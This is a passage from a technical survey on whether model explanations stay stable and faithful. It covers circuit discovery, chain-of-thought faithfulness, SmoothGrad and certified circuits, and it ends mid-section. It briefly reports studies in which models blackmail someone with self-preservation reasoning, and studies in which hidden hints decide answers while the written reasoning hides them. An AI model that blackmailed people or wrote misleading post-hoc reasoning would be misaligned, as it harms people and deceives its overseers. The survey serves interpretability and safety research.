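*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* provides the strongest evidence that one model uses several circuits for a task. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

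If the model itself uses different circuits for different templates, as they conclude, a task may have no complete circuit, because people can phrase it in unlimited ways. An engineer who adjusts a circuit to change the model's behaviour also couldn't rely on the change working for untested phrasings.

However, these templates are not paraphrases of one another. The verb after "The key from the cabinets" has to agree with the first noun, while the verb after "The keys that the guard" has to agree with the second. People call both tasks subject-verb agreement, but the model has to find the right noun in different places, so a change in the circuit could easily be justified.

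The researchers report a transfer test for one pair of prompts, which shared about 13 percent of the edges in their two circuits. They took the circuit found on one prompt, applied it to the other, and measured how much more probability the model gave to the correct verb form than to the wrong one (in percentage points):

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
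| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 35 | 34 | 26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 12 | 7 | −22 |

The senators' circuit made the model rank the wrong verb above the right one for the teachers prompt, but the teachers' circuit worked fairly well for the senators. The researchers offer this pair as an example of how transfer can fail, but one pair doesn't show how often circuits fail to transfer between templates.

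### Circuits that can replace each other

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, made transfer the main test. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three independent samples of each of four frequency bands and a mixed control set, which gave 75 circuits in total.

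In the largest model, most of the variation in the circuits' edges was unrelated to word frequency. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, which made them look specialised, but circuits from different samples of the same band scored only 0.39. None of the five models reached 0.8 even within a band.

The circuits' behaviour was much more consistent. A circuit found on one sample reached 99 to 102 percent of its original accuracy on another sample from the same band. Across bands, average accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

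Bayat Makou and colleagues then examined which edges accounted for the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of it in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict. In the largest model, the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14 percent, probably because ACDC had chosen different backups in different conditions.

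Edges that ACDC found in only one condition were useful in all of them. When the researchers added these edges to the strict core, accuracy rose 81 to 97 percent as much on the other conditions as on the one where ACDC had found them. If rare words had their own mechanism, its edges should have helped much less with common words.

Individual transfers varied more than the averages suggest. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. The gap mostly reversed on a second task, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

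To check that the test could also identify circuits that are not interchangeable, they trained small networks meant to have two mechanisms. The first token determines which rule the model should follow. Under one rule, it copies the answer from the prompt, and under the other, it uses only the query to recall the answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling the MLP blocks damaged only the recall.

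The same procedure gave a very different result on these six:

| | Word-frequency conditions | Two built-in mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, relative to their own condition | 81 to 97 percent | about −6 percent |

So the transfer test can detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these. It could miss the difference between two mechanisms that share many components, as mechanisms in a large language model might.

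### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of task can't be the whole explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main analyses on subject-verb agreement and again found that edges from one frequency band helped the other bands almost as much as those bands' own edges did. Both teams also tested Pythia-160M. The more important difference is that one team changed the grammar of the sentence, while the other kept a single sentence pattern and changed the words in it.

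Both conclusions could therefore be right. A model may handle "senator" and a rarer noun with the same mechanism, but need a different one when the subject moves to another part of the sentence. The templates study also found a circuit for each prompt separately, which gives noisier scores than averaging over prompts, as the frequency study did. Running the full transfer test across the grammatical templates would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

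The paraphrase figure of 0.80 from Méloux and colleagues is also consistent with this. Their paraphrase test omitted agreement, the task where the templates produced almost disjoint circuits. They also compared averaged circuits. If a dataset mixes several templates, its average already includes edges from all of them, so paraphrasing the whole set may change little. Individual prompts could therefore have much lower Jaccard indices than the averaged figure of 0.80.

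Even a perfect transfer result shows only that a circuit can perform the task on new inputs, not that the model normally uses that circuit. In the backup example, a circuit containing A would work wherever A is enough, even if the model had switched to relying on B.

Bayat Makou and colleagues partly address this with a further test. They moved internal activations from the model's run on an example in one frequency band into its run on an example from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output matched the example the activations came from at least 94 percent of the time. This shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for both bands. But the transplants that worked this well were mostly in late layers, so the model could still have computed that representation differently for each band.

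A flip between interchangeable circuits is harmless if the explanation is meant to list parts that are enough for the behaviour. It is a serious problem if someone plans to remove a dangerous ability by disabling the cited edges, because an uncited backup circuit could keep the ability working.

### How to run a transfer test

The transfer test is the circuit version of swapping explanations between two inputs. The tester finds several circuits on each set of prompts and tries every circuit on both sets. Several are needed to check that the difference between conditions is larger than the difference between samples of the same condition. Each circuit should also work on the prompts it was found on, since otherwise its failure on the other set is uninformative.

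The tester should keep only the edges that the circuit cites. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which lets uncited edges contribute to the circuit's accuracy. In the largest Pythia model, this lenient rule raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. It made a nearly useless circuit look almost complete, and it could easily hide any difference between two circuits.

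Bayat Makou and colleagues also treat an edge in their circuits as the same edge at every position in the text. This is a limited problem when the sentence pattern is fixed, but it could hide a real change between templates, because the model might use the same edge on the first noun in one template and on the second noun in another.

### Circuits for a single prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit from a single run, without an altered prompt. They start with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, they split its input from earlier components into separate signals and remove the most important ones until the head stops attending to the token in question. They include the removed signals in the circuit, then move back to the components that sent them and continue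 the search.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect object identification fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. Changing the opening words made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more, and the circuits fell into many smaller groups. An edit that barely affects one model's circuit can change another's, so a tester can't decide what counts as a small edit by looking at the prompt alone.

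Both GPT-2 groups use the same attention head to copy the answer. When the recipient's name comes second, as in "Tom and Anna", the signals that reach this head mark the second item of a pair. When the name comes first, the signals carry more general cues about parallel structure. An explanation that cited only heads would include this one both times and would not show the change in how the model finds the name. Citing the signals as well shows that change, but also gives the explanation more ways to flip.

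The evidence for a real change is suggestive. Franco and colleagues used one representative circuit from each group, and a language model described the signals. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the signals had descriptions that matched their strongest examples significantly better than random text. The comparison also relies on the same method that found the circuits, so it isn't an independent check.

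Some flips between single-prompt circuits clearly come from the method. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) applied EAP-IG to individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit found on one prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit averaged over the whole task recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance on the task.

In one example, the circuit found on a prompt failed on that prompt, but circuits found on other prompts for the same task worked on it. When this happens, the difference between the circuits is poor evidence that the model computed its answers differently. More likely, noisy scores put the wrong edges above the cutoff.

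Wu and Barez use this to find better circuits. They write nine paraphrases of a question, find a circuit for each version, and keep whichever best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3 percent of the edges in a Llama model recovered about 60 percent of its performance. Circuits found using only the original question needed about 52 percent of the edges to do as well.

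The best of ten circuits may have scored well by luck, so the researchers checked whether the candidates shared edges. For one prompt, 66 edges appeared in all of its 500-edge circuits and in the averaged circuit for the task. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one found on the original prompt. A tester who looked only at the original would have missed those 23 edges, and might have mistaken their appearance after a paraphrase for a change in the model.

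Attribution graphs also explain single prompts, but they cite the latents of a replacement model trained to imitate the original. Wu and Barez warn that these replacements often fail to reproduce the original's activations accurately. An edit could therefore flip the cited concepts by switching a latent on or off in the replacement, even if the original model hardly changes. Before attributing a flip to the original model, a tester should check how well the replacement matches it on the prompt before and after the edit.

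Scoring a circuit on one prompt can also go wrong. The usual faithfulness score is

(circuit − altered) / (original − altered),

where "circuit" is the circuit's output on the original prompt, and the other two terms are the full model's outputs on the original and altered prompts. A score of 1 is perfect. If the two prompts give nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero and a small error becomes enormous. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the distance from a perfect score rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit. The researchers found that such extreme scores usually come from the division and not from a bad circuit. Before treating a failed transfer between two prompts as a change in mechanism, the tester should look at the difference in outputs before dividing.

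## Testing chain-of-thought

The tester has to find the reasons in a chain of thought, whose text can vary from run to run. The text may also help cause the answer, because the model uses it as input when generating what follows, whereas a saliency map does not affect the model's output.

Asking a model for reasons can change the decision they are meant to explain. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices changed when models were asked to give a reason before answering. But reasoning written before an answer doesn't always determine it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an immediate answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the rest to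 support a conclusion it had already reached.

### Comparing reasons instead of wording

"Because of debt, not income" and "because of income, not debt" use exactly the same words, so a test that measures overlap in wording would miss a flip from one to the other. It could also report a flip when the model only rephrases the same reason.

The tester can instead draw up a fixed list of reasons and have a person or a language model mark which ones each text gives. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) did this with a list of 11 patterns in the reasoning behind risk estimates. Explanations from a GPT model were about three times as long as those from human experts and showed each pattern more often, by 26 percentage points on average. If a paraphrased question makes a model write more, it can likewise give more reasons even though its main reason is the same. Comparing only the main reason, or asking for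 a fixed number of reasons, reduces this problem.

Reasons are harder to match when models state them in their own words. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each, and asked for three to five key factors every time. The reasoning texts were fairly similar in meaning from run to run, scoring 0.66 to 0.89 on an automatic measure, depending on the model. Yet the lists of key factors had an average Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.13. The models may have cited different factors, but if the comparison treated "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different, much of the disagreement was only in the wording.

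### Sampling the noise floor

Suppose a loan model explains the same refusal 20 times and cites debt in 12 of the explanations. After a clerk corrects the application, it cites debt in 13 out of 20. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 3, so a change from 12 to 13 is no evidence of a flip. A fall from 18 to 4 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A tester who read only one explanation from each set could easily see a flip in the first case or miss the flip in the second.

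To compare whole texts or lists, the tester can calculate

change = (average similarity among repeats of the original) − (average similarity between original and altered runs).

A result near zero means that the edit changed the explanation no more than running the model again did. In the worked example from Bolla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's key factors after a paraphrase had a Jaccard index of 0.042 with the originals. The paraphrase may not explain most of that difference, because the model's average was only about 0.13 even when the question didn't change.

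Some testers avoid the noise by making the model always choose the most likely next word (greedy decoding). This hides the other reasons the model might have given, and it can make a test look better than it is. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two paraphrases of each of 200 questions and found that they were identical for 138 questions. With greedy decoding, identical prompts should give identical results, so comparing them tests nothing. A paraphrase can also include a step that the model was supposed to work out. One question described someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and a paraphrase replaced this with "the remaining 3".

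Repeated sampling can also test whether a stated reason affects what the model does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning up to a certain point and had the model write the rest many times. In scenarios where models sometimes blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did. If an edit to the prompt made such a sentence appear or disappear, the citation would flip, but we would learn little from the flip about why the model acted.

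### Reasons that change too easily

Contradictions are the clearest failures. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for inputs that make a model generate contradictory explanations. For example, a model might explain one answer with the claim that an image contains a dog and another with the claim that the same image contains no dog. They found a significant number of contradictions in a model that classifies how two sentences relate and explains its answers. At least one explanation in each contradictory pair must be wrong, but the error may be in the model's decision or in how it explains that decision.

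Most flips are not contradictions, since "high debt" and "short credit history" can both be true of one applicant. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for another clear failure, where the answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes wrong. They had models answer first and explain afterwards, so that bad reasoning couldn't make the answer wrong. Then they inserted tokens equal to a fifth of each question's length and searched for the ones that disrupted the explanation most.

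With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 54 percent of the correct answers stayed correct after the search. A language model judged the explanation wrong in 27 percent of those cases. The figure was 17 percent with randomly chosen tokens, so clutter in the question, rather than the search, caused much of the damage. The result also covers an unusual situation, in which the model had to answer before explaining. It solved only 16 percent of the problems this way, and an explanation written after the answer can't have helped to cause it.

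Small edits can also change the answer, in which case the explanation may be right to cite different reasons. Le and colleagues measured this in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 mini). They used 230 questions from each of four sets: ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (mostly science), a set about sports, and StrategyQA (general knowledge). They edited either the question or one step of the reasoning, and graded each edit on their scale from 0 (no effect on the argument) to 3 (clear support for another answer).

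Strength-0 edits to the question often changed more than 20 percent of the answers. One question compared the mass of a litre of feathers with that of a litre of iron nails. When the edit added a second litre of nails, the model's answer switched from the feathers having less mass to the feathers having more. The original reasoning, that iron is much denser, supported the first answer even more strongly after the edit.

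Weak edits to the reasoning, by contrast, almost never changed the answer, but many strong ones didn't either. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B changed its answer after 84 percent of the strongest edits to the question but only 29 percent of those to its reasoning. The effect of strong reasoning edits varied a lot between models and subjects, and the smaller Llama model nearly always followed them when reasoning about sports.

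The figures for strong edits to the reasoning are uncertain because most models had few such edits. The edits were also artificial, and Macar and colleagues found that inserting text the model didn't write had small and unstable effects on decisions, compared with resampling until the model wrote something suitable itself. Le and colleagues recorded answers rather than reasons, so their results don't show how often the reasons flipped, but they suggest that the written reasoning often has less influence on the answer than the question does.

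Newer and larger models change their answers less often. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen 3 models and found that size and long reasoning both made answers steadier under paraphrase, although many still flipped. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate. As answers become steadier, a larger share of the remaining failures will be in the reasons, and a test that checks only answers will miss them.

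### Reasons that stay the same when they should change

A missed change is harder to notice, because the explanation looks reliable. In the classic demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put a biasing hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that one answer was right. The hint changed models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of similar behaviour without planted hints. Leading models seemed to favour certain answers because of how a question was phrased, and then wrote arguments to support them.

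Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured what a hint does to the reasoning itself. They had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and defined the step's effect as

(chance of the original answer after the step) − (chance of the original answer before the step).

A small Qwen 3 model responded to 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58 percent of its responses contained at least one reasoning step that shifted the chance of a given answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15 percent did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95 percent of the time. In most of the hinted responses, the answer was effectively settled before the reasoning began.

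Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight model versions from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families on 200 factual questions, using documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training. In one setup, the model answered a question and then saw a source that disagreed. In another, the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. For questions about obscure subjects, the experiment produced 71 pairs in which the same model accepted the document's claim once and rejected it once.

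The reasoning in these pairs, where the answers differed, was almost as similar as in pairs with the same answer (0.784 against 0.817, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions). For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and also taught guitar. One response suggested that another person of that name might be a politician, as the document claimed, while the other rejected the claim. Only GPT-4o's reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer changed.

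This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Facts about an astronomer should stay the same whether or not the model relies on the document. The change was in which source the model relied on, which its explanation would express in phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Jeripity Venkata removed those phrases before measuring similarity, so the measure left out the text where a faithful explanation would most likely have changed. The two prompts also differed by much more than a tiny edit, and no model had more than 13 pairs. The result does show that an auditor who skims the facts in an explanation could miss the clause that identifies the model's source.

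Some models also produce internal reasoning that users don't normally see. In the three models that exposed it, this hidden text differed more between opposite answers than the visible explanation did (similarity of 0.709 against 0.787). Most of this gap came from Gemini, but the result suggests that testers should compare both texts where possible.

### Forecasts that move while the text does not

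Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared changes in a model's answer, its internal state and its text. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast real events from news articles. They removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in total, and measured three things:

- **The answer:** the change in the model's stated probability, averaged over three runs.
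- **The internal state:** the change in a probe trained on the model's activations to estimate whether its forecast was correct.
- **The text:** the change in the wording of the reasoning, beyond the variation among three runs on the full prompt.

Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23 percent), the text changed no more than it did between ordinary runs. The probe still moved in those cases, in the same direction as the forecast 79 percent of the time.

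Some of the 107 may be false alarms, since averages over three runs can differ by more than 5 points by chance, and three repeats give only a rough noise floor. The text measure compared wording, so it could have failed to detect a model dropping one crucial reason. Chance is a less likely explanation for the agreement between the probe and the forecast, because random error in the stated probability wouldn't make an internal measure move the same way so often. But the probe estimates confidence, so it can't show which article the model relied on.

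The model's explanations were much more transparent about evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted a misleading article, the model adopted and cited the false evidence on 81 percent of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 percent. A tester who only added evidence would have judged the explanations much more favourably than one who only removed it.

### What a steadiness score rewards

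A model that decides from a hidden hint could pass any continuity test by always writing the same textbook argument, just as a lender could avoid flips by sending everyone the same letter. A model that accurately reports which article changed its forecast would be more faithful but score worse.

The results from Bolla and colleagues seem to show this happening. They removed each cited concept from the question and checked whether the answer changed:

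| Model | Similarity of reasoning between runs | Share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 23% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.66 | 33% |

The model with the least steady reasoning cited the largest share of concepts that mattered. Across all questions and models, steadier answers also tended to cite fewer such concepts (a correlation of −0.47).

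However, random variation could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question in 7 out of 10 runs. Two runs on the unchanged question will disagree at least 42 percent of the time, so removing a concept will often seem to change the answer even if the concept was irrelevant. A model whose answers vary more would look more faithful for this reason alone. The test needs a control that repeats the unchanged question and subtracts the rate at which the answer changes anyway.

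A better score would penalize both reasons that change after weak edits and reasons that stay the same after strong ones. Le and colleagues take the rate at which answers change after the strongest edits and subtract the rate after the weakest ones. A tester could do the same for cited reasons. A model that always gives the same reasons would score zero, and so would one that picks reasons at random.

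The scale from Le and colleagues grades an edit's strength by its effect on the argument the model wrote, so it doesn't help when the real cause is missing from that argument. To catch hidden influences, the tester also needs edits that are shown to change the model's behaviour, such as deleting an article whose removal changes the forecast.

### Does reasoning matter more on harder tasks?

If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps should be tied more closely to its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by taking correct solutions, corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

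| Question set | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after the corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The maths problems had corrupted numbers while the other sets had misleading statements, so the kind of error could have caused part of the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also tested corrupted numbers on harder arithmetic, and the rate rose from 3.9 to 64.5 percent. Misleading statements in the easy maths problems had an effect only 6.5 percent of the time.

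Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend. A DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning followed the corrupted steps much less often, at most 17 percent of the time on any set. Human checks also lowered the estimated effect. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, people found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

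Du and colleagues found a similar pattern without inserting any errors. Responses to competition maths almost always contained at least one step that substantially changed the chance of the final answer, while responses to easier problems contained one less often. But these steps were hard to recognise by reading. In one solution, two steps began with similar wording about checking for mistakes. One had no effect, and the other found a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from 52 to 94 percent. Language models were also poor at picking out the important steps, so a tester should measure a step's effect by resampling.

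The difficulty of the question also affects how to interpret a flip. When the answer depends on the written steps, the text is part of the computation, so a flip may be warranted if the model reached the same answer by different reasoning. When the question is easy enough to answer without reasoning, the text provides little evidence of how the model reached its answer, whether or not it changes.

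This evidence supports relying more on written reasoning in hard tasks, but only where working through steps helps. Forecasting is hard mainly because the necessary information is often missing. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning, it still gave its usual answer to 67 percent of the questions. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So low accuracy alone does not show that the reasoning matters.

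Jia and Mu also tested only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it includes everything that influenced the answer. A model could follow its written steps closely and still leave out a hint that determined which steps it wrote.

The link can also weaken as models improve. Du and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on the same maths problems. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 25 percent with the smaller model to 39 percent with the larger one. A new model may almost immediately solve a problem that its predecessor had to work through, so the tester should repeat these tests whenever the model changes.

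## Ways to make explanations steadier, and what they cost

If testing shows that many flips come from the explanation method, its developer can average the scores over nearby inputs, change the model, leave out doubtful items, or report several answers. The developer of a language model can also train it to give steadier reasons. All of these can prevent unwarranted flips, but they can also hide a change the reader needs to see.

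### Averaging over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = E[∇f(x + z)].

Here E is the average, ∇f is the gradient of the model's output, and z is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A larger σ averages over a wider neighbourhood.

The model f(x) = |x| has a gradient of −1 below zero and 1 above it, so the effect of raising x reverses at zero. SmoothGrad's score is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function, and it rises gradually from −1 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the score is −0.08 at x = −0.01 and 0.08 at x = 0.01. A small increase in x lowers the output at a rate of 1 at the first point and raises it at the same rate at the second. A reader who saw only the smoothed scores would conclude that x hardly matters at either point, and would miss that its effect reverses between them.

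Smoothing the scores can also create flips. Suppose the model is |x| + 0.5y, and the explanation cites whichever feature has the larger score, ignoring the sign. The plain gradient gives x a score of 1 on both sides of zero and y a score of 0.5, so the explanation cites x everywhere except at zero, where |x| has no gradient. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's score for x falls below 0.5 whenever x is within 0.067 of zero, so the citation flips to y when x enters that range and back to x when it leaves.

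Averaging works much better when the gradient varies on a scale too small to matter. One example is the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) + 2y. Its output never differs from x + 2y by more than 0.01, but its gradient for x varies between −9 and 11, and the explanation switches between citing x and citing y more than 600 times as x rises from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 scores x at 1 and y at 2 throughout, so it always cites y, which is the right answer for anyone interested in changes of about 0.1.

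The faithfulness of a smoothed explanation depends on the size of the input change it is meant to describe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a standard measure, infidelity, which uses the explanation's scores to predict how the output will change when the input does, and averages the squared error. For the function |x| at x = 0.05, the plain gradient is 1 and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives 0.38. For changes smaller than 0.05, the plain gradient predicts the effect exactly, while SmoothGrad underestimates it by 62 percent. For random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, SmoothGrad's average squared error is 45 percent lower than the plain gradient's.

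If the tester perturbs the input with the same noise that SmoothGrad uses, no other set of scores can do better than SmoothGrad's on this measure. The choice of test noise can therefore determine which method scores best. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a similar result for a method that samples explanations and smooths them with a statistical test. The method slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures, but significantly raised it on the paper's own robust versions of those measures.

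Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and supported this with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, put a limit on this loss by showing that, on average, the smoothed map differs from the plain gradient map by at most Λσ√m, where Λ depends on the network's weights, σ is the noise level, and m is the number of input values. Doubling the noise doubles this limit, although the actual difference may be much smaller.

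Ye and Farnia also show that smoothing makes maps steadier, but under retraining on slightly different data rather than under changes to the input. They suggest choosing the noise to suit the map's purpose. A developer debugging a mistake needs to see what that particular network did, while a scientist looking for signs of disease in medical images wants a map that another training run would reproduce.

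Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing methods in effect explain a surrogate model, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". They point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a grainy map may be accurate. However, no single rate describes how much faithfulness is lost for a given gain in stability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe faithfulness directly and that existing measures capture different notions of it.

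### Changing the model

Replacing ReLU units with softplus ones makes gradient maps steadier but less exact. With sharpness β, a softplus unit's output differs from a ReLU's by at most ln(2)/β, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β/4. Halving β halves the limit on how fast that slope can change but doubles the largest gap between the two outputs.

The scores can be wrong even when the outputs nearly agree. With β = 20, the softplus and ReLU outputs differ by at most 0.035, but for a unit whose total input is 0.01, the softplus slope is 0.55 and the ReLU slope is 1.

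A developer can keep the original network for decisions and use the softened copy only for explanations, but those explanations then describe the copy. A lender who did this would have to show that the copy refuses people for the same reasons as the original. If the softened network also makes the decisions, the explanations describe the right model, but some decisions may change, and anyone the original network refused still needs an explanation of that network.

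The same applies to robust training, which teaches a network to resist worst-case perturbations. Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore has robust explanations automatically, but making the model robust has drawbacks.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured the cost on three image datasets. They compared ordinary training, robust training, and robust training with an extra step that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The blurring is part of the network that makes the predictions, so the maps still describe that network. The last column below compares the relative change in the gradient map with the change in the model's raw outputs (lower is steadier):

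| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Map change relative to output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 11.03 |
| | Robust | 79.9% | 67.7% | 13.12 |
| | Robust with blurring | 80.3% | 66.8% | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.33 |
| | Robust | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.55 |
| | Robust with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 2.54 |
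| ImageNette (larger photographs) | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 2.74 |
| | Robust | 70.8% | 12.2% | 2.88 |
| | Robust with blurring | 66.6% | 13.5% | 2.77 |

Robust training made the maps steadier when the researchers added random noise to the images, but it worsened the ratio in the last column. One likely reason is that robust training keeps the outputs from changing much, so the same change in the map produces a higher ratio. Blurring only partly corrected the problem.

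Blurring did not reduce measured faithfulness, so the main drawback was lower accuracy. On ImageNette, the error rate rose from 3.7 to 29.2 percent with robust training, and to 33.4 percent when blurring was added. The comparison of maps excludes those extra errors because it uses only images that all three networks classified correctly. In a separate study, 65 people rated the maps from the blurred network as more sufficient and trustworthy, but people can't tell from a map's appearance whether it is faithful.

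Text classifiers gave a more favourable result in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), where making them more robust also improved the measured faithfulness of their explanations. The paper tested only a few model types and cautions that its faithfulness measures are not comprehensive.

Developers can also train a model to keep its explanations stable. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) train a model so that its top k features keep their rank, which deals with near-ties directly. But a credit model trained this way might depend more on debt than on credit history just because a clear gap between them makes its letters steadier, even if debt is no better at predicting default.

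Training on explanations can change how a model behaves. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to produce gradients resembling the saliency maps of a robust network, and the trained networks became more robust to adversarial attacks. But *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that constraining attributions during training could make them more plausible to people, while improving their faithfulness only in some combinations of dataset, network and explanation method.

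### Certifying some components and abstaining on others

A developer can also stop forcing a yes-or-no decision about every item. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this for circuits. They start with any circuit-finding method and a set of examples of one behaviour or concept, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and proceed as follows:

1. Delete each example with probability p.
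2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, starting from the full set each time, and count how often each component appears.
4. Mark a component "in" if it appears in more than a share t of the runs, "out" if it is missing from more than a share t, and "abstain" otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the components marked "in". A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs.

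The guarantee covers a certain number of edits to the set of examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. That number, the radius, is the integer part of

log(1.5 − t) / log(p).

To see why, suppose someone replaces r examples. A run deletes all r of them with probability pʳ, in which case the replacements don't affect its result. So the replacements can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above t keeps its majority as long as t − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

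With t = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the radius is 5. A share of 0.95 stays at or above 0.54 after five replacements, but a sixth could lower it to 0.48. With p = 0.5, the radius is 0, because a single replacement could lower the share to 0.45.

The proof shows only that a component keeps its majority within the radius, so its share can still fall below the threshold. If the share fell from 0.96 to 0.55 after five edits, a new run of the procedure would abstain on the component and drop it from the circuit. The theorem as stated rules out a change from "in" to "abstain" as well as from "in" to "out", but the proof rules out only the second. An explanation that cites only the "in" components can therefore still flip.

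To test a circuit for an image class, Anani and colleagues switched off every component outside it and measured accuracy on pictures of that class. These are results for ResNet-101, with each kind of circuit at its best size:

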